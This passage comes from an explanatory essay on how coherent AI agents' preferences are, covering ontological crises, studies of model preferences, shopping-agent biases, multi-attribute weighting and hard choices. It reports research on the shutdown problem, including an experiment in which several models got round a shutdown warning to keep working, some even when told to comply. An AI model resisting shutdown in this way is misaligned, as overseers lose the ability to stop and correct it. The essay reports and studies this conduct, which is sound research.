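| The crew can wear wax and tie him to the mast | Sail past, tied up and listening | Hears the song and gets home early |

He switches twice between sailing past and staying away, but throughout he prefers getting home early to getting home late, and getting home late to dying. Anyone who recorded only his choice of route would think he kept changing his mind.

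An agent can also allow for a branch before knowing what is on it. Hammond inserts a point at which something unforeseen may happen with probability η, and values the path as

(1 − η) × (value of the known continuation) + η × (value of the unforeseen one)

The agent has to estimate the last number, much as chess programs estimate the value of positions they can't analyse to the end. Hammond's main result is that the standard argument for maximising expected utility still holds for trees completed this way. As in reverse Bayesianism, ignoring the unforeseen branches recovers the original probabilities.

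Suppose the ticket program assigns a 10% chance to the £199 ticket lacking something worth £40. That ticket then scores 0.9 × (−259) + 0.1 × (−299) = −263. The £200 ticket it already holds scores −260, so it rejects the exchange. If it put the chance at 1%, the £199 ticket would score −259.4 and it would accept. Both versions are coherent, but only the first protects the traveller. Hammond acknowledges this limit and holds that full rationality would also require the agent's estimates to be justified, which coherence alone can't ensure.

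### Translating old goals into a new model

Sometimes a new model doesn't contain the things the agent's goal refers to. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and its goal is then no longer well defined. An agent whose goal refers only to its own sensory inputs avoids the problem. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory because the designers want the agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a stand-in for the world.

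His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then apply the old utility function. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see match as closely as possible. In his test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

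The corridor is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also carries over the old goal's omissions. Suppose the ticket program's new model distinguishes refundable tickets from non-refundable ones. Both kinds would still translate into the same old record of price and duration, so the program would score them equally. Someone would have to specify that the traveller values a refund at £40, because that figure can't be derived from the program's old preferences.

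### Whether a reversed preference is incoherent

A preference that reverses because the agent's model has gained a feature isn't incoherent in itself, since the consistency conditions apply to preferences held at one time. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a diner who prefers fish to soup until she tastes a soup with turmeric, a spice she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, but still prefers fish to soup without it. Cadilhac and colleagues count this as a change in her basic preferences. But if the soup she used to turn down never contained turmeric, she has kept her old preference and added a new one. Her present preferences are consistent either way.

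Learning to represent a new feature doesn't justify every reversal of preference, though. Suppose the program starts recording refundability and also starts choosing £120 tickets over £100 ones with the same duration and refund terms. It used to rank such tickets the other way round, and nothing in its new model explains the reversal. The change would violate Karni and Vierø's conditions, even though the new preferences might still be consistent with one another.

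A reversal can also cost money. Suppose the program exchanges its refundable ticket for the £199 one, and the developer then adds refundability to its model, valuing it at £40. The trader offers the refundable ticket back for £30, and the program accepts. The traveller has her original ticket again, but has paid £229 for it instead of £200. Although this resembles a money pump, the program's preferences were consistent before and after the change, and the trader can't repeat the trick because the program now wants at least £40 to give up a refund. The program lost money because it knew less than the trader, and Gustafsson doesn't think such a loss is necessarily a sign of irrationality.

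Thorstad's discussion of shutdown buttons depends on the same kind of growth. Thornley proved one of the theorems behind the shutdown problem, which assumes that an agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to its shutdown button. A history is a sequence of actions and the states that follow them. Given this and some further assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop anyone from pressing the button.

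Thorstad adds an earlier step, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, so an agent that cares only about results may now prefer to be switched off. It also changes the histories, because blocking the button after a request means defying someone, so an agent that cares about people's wishes need not be indifferent between blocking and pressing the button. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once he has asked. The dog isn't contradicting itself, and neither is an agent that has a preference only when there is a request.

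Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88 to 95% of the time and went on solving problems. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The results don't show whether the instruction changed what the models expected to happen or which history they preferred.

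Thorstad's argument shows only that indifference may end when a human makes a request. An agent that cared nothing for people's wishes could remain indifferent, and he says that anyone who expects AI systems to be like that needs to argue for it. For the indifference to end, the agent's model must also include the request. If the model includes only what happens to the button, the agent cannot distinguish a history with a request from one without, so it cannot treat them differently.

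## Can tests on AI systems tell incoherence from an unrecorded feature?

An experimenter who suspects that an unrecorded feature affects choices can vary it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choices change. Researchers have done this with language models for the order of the options and a few kinds of sales message, but for little else. So when a model's choices break a consistency condition, researchers often can't tell whether the choices are incoherent or depend on a feature the experimenters left out.

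### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The researchers had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time by replying "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as the model receiving a pet parrot. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

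They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of picking x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a bicycle 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. When such a fit predicts choices that the researchers held back, a single set of utilities accounts for most of what the model does.

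Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. More capable models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

The researchers took decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are complete. This is the weaker part of the case, because a model that has to pick an option may answer decisively even if it has a preferential gap between the options.

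To check whether the results depended on wording, they also translated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, so the overall ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording. Even with a high correlation, the preference between two options with similar utilities could still flip from one version to another.

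The order in which the options were listed mattered more. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o replied "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always replying "A" indicates indifference in a model that has to choose. They therefore average the two orders, which counts such replies as a 50% preference for each option. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

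These three sums are too far apart to establish indifference. A small-improvement test would raise the $3,000 to $3,010. If the model still replied "A" in both orders, it might have a preferential gap, or its bias toward the first option might outweigh $10. A choice between $3,000 and $3,010 would help distinguish these explanations. A model is unlikely to have a preferential gap between two sums of money, but one with that bias would choose the $3,000 whenever it was listed first.

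### Where the fitted utilities break down

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences hold up as an outcome gradually improves. They expanded statements from *Utility Engineering* into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. By transitivity, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 checked them, which left 100 of the original 146. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with half of the trials in each order.

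The main measure is the share of ladders along which the model's chance of picking the statement never falls. It averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than using a larger one.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

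When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. A different ranking of the versions therefore can't explain the reversals. A model that prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to B, and B to version 5 has cyclic preferences over three fixed pieces of text.

A single small dip in win rate fails a whole ladder, even though steadily rising curves fitted the results well, with an average R² of 0.93. The measure also passes a flat line, so a model that always replied "A" would score 100% with a win rate of exactly half at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate barely rose along the ladders, so part of its score may come from ignoring the improvements.

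The reversals also vary by topic. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% of the time on personal freedom. A stronger statement about freedom might imply harm to other people, which could matter more beside some comparison statements than others. The cycles would then resemble Maurice's, with a feature that appears in only some comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues checked their ladders for such confusions but did not vary the comparisons to test for them. Even so, their cycles are among the better evidence of incoherence in language models, because each statement's wording stays the same across comparisons.

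Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a person's tastes and asked them to put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that person. They asked either for the most the person would pay for an item or for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

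Suppose a model's answers put the most a traveller would pay at $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y, and the flights cost $300 and $340. The traveller gains $100 from X and $120 from Y, so Y is better by $20. If the model's next answer is that Y must become $10 cheaper to match X, no single set of values fits its answers.

The researchers put 300 such questions to each of six models, 15 times each. No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers in 1 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8, counting only cases too clear to be random variation. The best-fitting values left an error of 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels.

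An unrecorded feature could explain some of this. The questions about a single item showed no price, while the questions about two offers showed both prices, and a model might take a higher price as a sign of a better hotel. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so they can't separate the effects of wording and task. They also assume that a dollar matters equally at every price, which is false for someone with a strict budget. They did not test people, who would probably fail too, since the students reversed their ranking of two jobs when asked to name a salary.

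A third study, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), reproduced the original finding in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. The study then tested whether these preferences affected the models' writing. The models wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Blind judges chose the piece written for an outcome the model ranked highly in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

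The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the preferred piece 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also had some effect, because they wrote worse when the cause was plainly harmful. A model may rank two outcomes consistently without working harder for the better one, so this isn't a contradiction in its preferences. The fitted utilities predict answers to more questions of the same form very well, but they predict much less reliably what a model will do when someone asks for a price or a piece of work.

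### Position and sales messages in shopping

Shopping experiments let researchers hold price and quality fixed while changing something else. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, an agent looked at two product pages and put one product in its basket. Sometimes a message was added under one product's title. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product when ratings and prices were equal.

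| Model | Product seen first | Product with the message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +92.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −50.5 | +35.4 |
| GPT-4o | −39.5 | +62.1 |
| GPT-5 | −5.1 (not significant) | +53.3 |

Thirty people who made similar choices, without the matching of ratings and prices, shifted by about 4 points for order and 10 for messages.

The experimenters call the messages nudges, meaning cues that steer a choice without restricting it. But some of them describe things a buyer would want to know, such as free shipping, a free second item, or a final sale with no returns. An agent that avoids a product it can't return is responding to the feature that the original ticket program lacks. The message with the largest effect described the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, which would be decent evidence of quality if it were true. The average effect of the messages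 therefore mixes sensible responses with doubtful ones.

Choosing by position is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash the second. A model might have learned that shops list their best products first, but the order can't justify both preferences.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much a product's position was worth to its seller. They arranged eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17%. An earlier preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row. Someone who compared its purchases before and after the update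 without recording the version would see its preferences reverse for no apparent reason.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. By contrast, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, telling agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations almost removed the effect of the messages. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that the agents treated the messages as reasons whose weight depended on the user's wishes. The effect of position looks like a fault in how the models choose, because it persisted even when they were told to ignore it.

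Allouah and colleagues also offered products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one more than 25% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%. The newer GPT-4.1 still failed to choose a product with a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. A preferential gap is a poor explanation for these failures because the products differed only in price. Either the products' positions outweighed the discount, or the models didn't properly account for it.

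Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used price to measure many features on the same scale. They added a sentence to one of two products with the same specifications and ratings, then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The audit covered headphones and coffee machines, with 113,472 trials on seven models. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of sentence. But the price increases that brought this rate down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, a difference that the choice rates at equal prices did not show.

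A win rate of 50% can mislead too. If a model always picks the first product and the experimenter balances the order, each product wins half the time and the model appears indifferent. Buecheler and colleagues treat this as a warning for every experiment based on choices. The warning applies to *Utility Engineering*, whose averaging could turn a strong response to position into a tie between outcomes.

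Some of their sentences add information, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose the product, but others only restate it. For example, one product's page said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The first wording produced one of the largest price premiums. Since the facts are the same, this violates frame invariance unless the model treats a seller's choice of words as evidence about the product. This is one of the clearest cases of inconsistency among the shopping results.

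### Counting contradictions and pricing them

A simple way to measure inconsistency is to look for cycles. The strong axiom of revealed preference extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. If an agent's choices rank x above y and y above z, it must never pick z from a menu that contains x. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package that analyses choices, applies this axiom to GPT-4o mini. The model handled office tasks such as routing customer complaints and screening job applicants. For each case it chose from 15 menus, each offering two or three of five possible actions. With random sampling turned off, the share of cases without a contradiction ranged from 74% for job applicants to 92% for computer alerts.

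In one case, the model preferred giving an applicant a phone interview to putting the application on hold. When rejection was added to the menu, it chose the hold. The model might have inferred something from the longer menu, as the diner did about the steak from the snails, since a hold looks more generous beside a rejection. But PrefGraph found that adding an extreme action at either end of the scale often pulled the choice towards the middle. This suggests that the model was favouring middle options as a rule of thumb more than learning something about the applicant from each menu.

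*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that under such a rule, an added option can reverse a choice even when the agent considers the same features throughout. Suppose an agent ranks options separately on price and comfort, and tends to choose those with high ranks. Ticket X is cheaper than Y, but Y is more comfortable. A new ticket, Z, is worse than X on both features but cheaper than Y. Adding Z moves Y from second to third on price and leaves X's ranks unchanged, so X can overtake Y, which breaks the axiom even though the agent's rule hasn't changed.

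Counting treats trivial and costly contradictions alike. The money pump index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced in 2011, estimates the cost. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example that includes two purchases like these:

| | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket at the same prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | X | $11 | $8 |
| Week 2 | Y | $9 | $7 |

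In week 1, the shopper paid $3 more for X than Y would have cost, so X seemed worth at least $3 more to them. In week 2, they paid $2 more for Y. A trader who supplied the two upgrades could make $5 from a shopper who spent $20, so the index is 5/20, or 25%. In general,

index = money a trader could extract around the cycle ÷ total spending in the cycle

For a longer record, researchers average the index over all the cycles. That can be impractical, because 25 purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of ten. Kader therefore estimates the average from random samples.

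The index assumes that a basket is the same option in both weeks. If X contains ice cream and only week 1 was hot, the trader can't collect the $5. Researchers also can compute the index only from purchases at known prices, so they can't apply it directly to choices between statements about the world.

Other measures suit an agent that answers the same question differently each time. Randomness isn't always a fault. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that learning systems take random actions to explore. A random utility test asks whether the answers could come from a stable mix of rankings, from which the agent draws one each time it chooses. The Thurstonian model is one example. Any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so every stable mix must satisfy

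P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

If all three probabilities are 65%, they add up to 1.95, and a stable mix can explain them even though the majority choices form a cycle. If all three are 80%, they add up to 2.4, and no stable mix can explain them.

PrefGraph ran a random utility test on 20 answers per menu from GPT-4o mini. Between 30% and 90% of cases passed, depending on the task and instructions. The model gave mixed answers on only 8 to 12% of menus, so most failures came from contradictions that it repeated consistently.

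### Hidden context in training data

Rankings may also be mixed because they come from different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' preferences but is absent from the data. Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The standard method gives each answer a single score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. The paper proves that if every pair is equally likely to come up, this method ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer.

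Suppose a developer trains a ticket program on travellers' comparisons of three tickets for journeys of the same length. A refund is worth nothing to the 60% of travellers whose plans are fixed, and £40 to the rest. The data don't record which group each traveller belongs to.

| Ticket | Value, fixed plans (60%) | Value, uncertain plans (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: £100, non-refundable | −100 | −100 | −100 | (60% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 60% |
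| B: £120, refundable | −120 | −80 | −104 | (40% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 70% |
| C: £130, refundable | −130 | −90 | −114 | (40% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 20% |

The method ranks B first because B always beats C, although A has the higher average value and most travellers prefer A to B. If the developer removed C from the data, A would come first, because it beats B 60% of the time. An observer would see the learned ranking of A and B reverse when C is added or removed, even though nobody prefers C to B and no traveller's preferences have changed.

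The best-fitting scores must predict each ticket's actual total of wins. A ticket with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any opponent, so it must have more wins in total. The scores therefore rank the tickets in the same order as the Borda counts do.

The trained program is coherent because it gives every ticket one score. It would pass a coherence test, which would not reveal the disagreement in its data. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead, because a wide range can indicate that the raters' preferences depended on something nobody recorded.

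### A test that would separate the explanations

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Five steps would narrow down the cause.

1. Repeat each choice, for instance 20 times, in separate conversations.
2. Vary the order and wording at random, and record which version the agent saw. Averaging alone would make a response to position look like indifference.
3. Change one suspected feature at a time. The auditor who logs only price and duration could offer the same two tickets with and without refunds.
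4. Improve one option slightly, then by larger amounts.
5. Let the agent hold A, and charge it a small fee for each swap around the cycle and back to A.

With three pairs, two orders, four wordings and 20 repeats, the first two steps take 480 answers. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Repeated choices | Changing the suspected feature | Slight improvement | Paid swaps back to A |
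|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded feature | Stable when the feature is fixed | The choice follows the feature | Matters only if the options were close | The agent stops paying when the feature is fixed |
| Tie | May vary | No consistent effect | Settles the choice | The agent refuses |
| Preferential gap | May vary | No consistent effect | Usually no effect | The agent may accept, unless it remembers what it gave up |
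| Random error | Vary | No consistent effect | Raises the chance of a better choice | The agent accepts occasionally |
| Cyclic preferences | Stable | The cycle remains | The cycle remains | The agent keeps paying |

The paid swaps need the most care. The last A must match the first in every feature that affected the earlier choices, including its position and wording. The agent should pay from a budget it can use for something else, so that the fee is a real cost. An agent with cyclic preferences might refuse the final swap only because it remembers the earlier ones, so the auditor should also run each swap in a new conversation that states what the agent holds but not how it got there. If the agent pays in the new conversations but refuses in the long one, its preferences are still cyclic, and it refuses because it remembers the earlier swaps.

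Buecheler and colleagues come closest to this design. They collected 24 answers for each pair of products at each price, balanced the order, isolated one sentence at a time, raised prices in small steps and tried four wordings on some of the sentences. But they compared products only in pairs, so they couldn't detect a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues could detect cycles, and they repeated their tests, used both orders and included graded improvements, but they didn't isolate the features that might explain the reversals. Mazeika and colleagues varied order, wording and labels, and their example of the car and the money is a rough version of the fourth step. None of these researchers offered an agent a paid swap back to an option it had given up.

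Even the full test can rule out only features that somebody thought to vary. It also can't detect a feature missing from the program's model, so the original ticket program would pass every step and still buy the traveller a ticket she couldn't return.

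## How designers can make trade-offs consistent

A designer who wants an agent to pass such tests has to decide how much of one recorded feature makes up for a loss of another, and make the agent apply that decision in every choice. The ticket program does this with a single rate, £20 an hour. Many agents have more features to weigh, and the people they serve can't always say how much of one feature they would trade for another.

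### Finding the weights

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard method, multi-attribute utility, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The designer scores each option on each feature, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and in the simplest case adds up the scores using weights that sum to 1:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

In swing weighting, a designer sets weights by asking a traveller to compare moves from the worst level of each feature to the best. Asking only how important price is won't give a usable weight, because the answer depends on how much prices vary. Suppose prices run from £100 to £200 and durations from two hours to seven. The traveller imagines a £200, seven-hour ticket and says whether she would rather take £100 or five hours off. If she values time at £20 an hour, she finds the two improvements equally good, so each feature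 gets a weight of 0.5. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats this step as critical to exploring trade-offs with experts and decision makers.

In a second method, she chooses between a certain £100, seven-hour ticket and a gamble that gives her a £100, two-hour ticket with probability p and a £200, seven-hour ticket otherwise. The value of p that makes the two equally attractive to her is the weight on price. Using both methods is worthwhile because people's answers can depend on the form of the question, as they did when students compared jobs and then named salaries.

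The weights are valid only for the ranges used to find them. Suppose a program keeps both weights at 0.5 but rescales the scores to fit the options on each menu. It compares ticket A (£100, five hours) with ticket B (£120, three hours), and a third ticket sets the range.

| Third ticket | Score of A | Score of B | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100, 8 hours | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| £200, 3 hours | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |

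Neither extra ticket is worth buying, since the first is a slower version of A and the second is a more expensive version of B. Yet swapping one for the other reverses the choice between A and B, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Designers can prevent this by using the same fixed ranges for every menu.

### When a weighted sum is legitimate

A sum can represent someone's preferences only if the features don't interact. The usual test is mutual preferential independence, which requires that whenever two options have the same levels of some features, the person's preference between them doesn't depend on what those levels are.

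Suppose some tickets are refundable and some come with insurance that repays the fare if the traveller's plans change. Either feature is worth £40 to her, but having both is worth no more. She would pay £30 extra to make an uninsured ticket refundable, but not an insured one. Her trade-off between price and refundability depends on the insurance, so the test fails. A program that added £40 for each feature would pay up to £40 for protection she already had.

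With three or more features, passing the test guarantees that some sum fits her preferences, given technical conditions such as continuity. The scores in the sum needn't change at a constant rate, since the seventh hour of a journey may be worse than the second. With only two features, her trade-offs must also be consistent with each other. Suppose she is indifferent between a three-hour journey for £100 and a two-hour journey for £120, and between a four-and-a-half-hour journey for £120 and a three-hour journey for £150. She must then be indifferent between a four-and-a-half-hour journey for £100 and a two-hour journey for £150.

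Gambles require a stricter test. Suppose one gamble uses a coin flip to give a traveller either a ticket with both a refund and insurance or a ticket with neither. Another gives her either a ticket with only a refund or a ticket with only insurance. A weighted sum gives the two gambles the same value, but the traveller prefers the second because it always gives her some protection.

The designer can fix this by merging the two features into one, "money back if plans change", or by adding a term for the interaction. If her attitude to gambles over each feature doesn't depend on the level of the other, the two-feature formula is

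u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x)u₂(y)

When the weights add up to 1, the last term is zero, leaving a weighted sum. For a refund and insurance, both weights are 1, so either protection alone scores 1 and both together score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, treat the additive model as central but also review non-additive models and some that allow intransitive preferences.

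### One score or several

Scalarisation turns several objectives into one score. A Pareto method keeps the objectives separate and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The ticket program that kept carbon emissions separate used this rule.

Self-driving cars show why engineers often want a single score. Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van. It can brake and wait, squeeze past slowly, or cross into the oncoming lane to pass with more room. These trajectories differ in delay, comfort and risk, and none is best on every measure. A Pareto method would return all three, but the car has to choose one within a fraction of a second, and a weighted sum lets it do so by giving each trajectory a single score.

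Rules for allocating donated livers allow more time. A committee can spend months deciding how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would gain the most years of life. Suppose it scores three policies out of 10:

| Policy | Helping the sickest | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest benefit first | 2 | 10 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 |

A weighted sum never selects the mixed policy, because that policy always scores 5 and the better of the other two scores at least 6 whatever the weights. A Pareto method keeps the mixed policy as an option, and the committee might choose it because it avoids badly neglecting either group. Once a liver is available, though, doctors have hours rather than months to decide, so the committee's policy must rank patients.

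Pareto methods also return longer lists as the number of features grows. With 100 options whose scores on each feature are random and unrelated, the list contains about 5 options on average for two features and about 14 for three.

### Why neither method recognises a hard choice

The philosopher Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025, revised in 2026) that agents built on these methods can't recognise hard choices, by which he means choices between options separated by a preferential gap. Scalarisation gives every option a number, so any two options are ranked or tied. If two trips score the same, a £1 discount on one makes the agent choose it, even if the person the agent serves would still have no preference.

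A Pareto method makes the opposite mistake. It leaves options unranked after a small improvement, which is right for a gap, but it does this for nearly every trade-off, so it can't distinguish a gap from a tie or a clear preference. For the traveller, three hours for £100 and two hours for £120 are tied, so a £1 discount on either should settle the choice, but a Pareto comparison of price and duration still leaves them unranked. If carbon is also compared, the method can't rank a flight that saves four hours but emits one extra kilogram against the alternative, though many travellers would find that choice easy.

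Wang argues that this creates three alignment problems. First, the agent's behaviour is alien to people, who can notice that a choice is hard and stop to think. Second, training an agent on people's preferences becomes unreliable, because their answers to hard choices may not reflect a ranking they already had. Third, giving an agent several objectives doesn't work when those objectives conflict and nothing determines how to trade them off.

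The training-data problem is the most serious for a designer, because it can distort what an agent learns about easy choices as well as hard ones. Alien behaviour matters less when little is at stake. For example, a traveller may not care whether her program recognised a hard choice between two similar hotels.

### An ensemble that must agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models, programs that each score the options. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher. Suppose an agent planning a city break rates cities out of 10 on cost, where a higher score means cheaper, and on architecture. Lisbon gets 8 and 4, and Barcelona gets 5 and 8. One model weights the features equally, and the other gives cost a weight of 0.7 and architecture 0.3. The first model scores Barcelona higher and the second scores Lisbon higher, so the agent prefers neither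 city to the other.

| Weights on cost and architecture | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon, cost score 8.5 | Lisbon, cost score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.15 | 8.2 |

The first model ranks Barcelona higher and the second ranks Lisbon higher. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper changes neither ranking, so by the small-improvement test there is a gap between the cities rather than a tie. Once Lisbon's cost score passes 9, both models rank it higher, whereas a Pareto method would leave the cities unranked however cheap Lisbon became. When both models rank the same city higher, so does every model with weights between theirs, because the scores are weighted sums.

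The result depends heavily on which weights the designer includes. Lisbon beats Barcelona only when the weight on cost is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so an ensemble with weights of 0.4 and 0.55 on cost would choose Barcelona unanimously. The range of weights should therefore come from the traveller. For instance, the designer could record the range she won't narrow when answering the swing questions. If the models differ only because of randomness in training, a split may be due to too little information about her preferences rather than a gap in them. More data should reduce disagreement caused by missing information, but not disagreement caused by a gap in her preferences.

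Wang did not test the idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports a small simulation of a related design. A simulated person has two hidden utility functions over options numbered from 1 to 9. When she is offered a set of options, she keeps every option that scores highest on at least one of the functions.

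For example, option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, both higher than option 2.8's 7.25 and 1.79, so she keeps only 6.8. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, the first lower than 6.8's and the second higher, so she keeps both when choosing between 5.2 and 6.8. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a statistical model recovered two functions that would produce the same choices.

This is encouraging because it shows that a system can learn where someone's gaps are if she is allowed to report them. But the simulated person followed the rule the model assumed, and the model was given the number of functions, two. Real people may not fit either assumption. The simulation also didn't test whether an agent using the functions would make better decisions.

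### Handing hard choices to people

Ruth Chang proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices, stop and wait for a person. She counts a choice as hard when the options are comparable but on a par, like the lemon sorbet and the apple pie. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that a machine may pick at random when it faces uncertainty, vagueness or options that nobody can compare, but not when the options are on a par. If she is right, a program that picks at random whenever its models rank the options differently is making a mistake, even if it never loses money.

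Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project led by Chang to develop such systems. In hiring, the software would flag a hard choice between two candidates to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most in that situation, and its answer would shape both this decision and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also prototyping an app to guide individuals through their own hard choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show whether the approach is workable but not how well it would perform in a large company.

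In the city example, the traveller's answer could make later choices more consistent. If she decides that architecture matters enough to choose Barcelona, her weight on cost must be below 4/7. The designer can then replace the model that gives cost a weight of 0.7 with one that gives it 0.55, and the agent will handle similar trips without asking. Until the traveller answers, the designer should not record the two cities as tied, because the agent would then automatically choose Lisbon if it became slightly cheaper.

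Wang objects that a person in the loop is not enough in many settings. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres while someone takes five seconds to answer. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions would also ask so often that delegating to it would save little effort. He thinks people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, but no known technique lets an agent do so.

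These objections limit Chang's proposal, but not in hiring, where a committee has days to reply. In the car, the designer has to settle the trade-off in advance or choose a default such as slowing down. The default also favours some objectives over others, so either way the designer makes the hard choice for everyone on the road.

### When forced choices look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues give a formal reason to let people report gaps. They study an assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a person and must learn her utilities from her choices. The robot has a new plan and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she can approve the plan or switch the robot off, which keeps things as they are.

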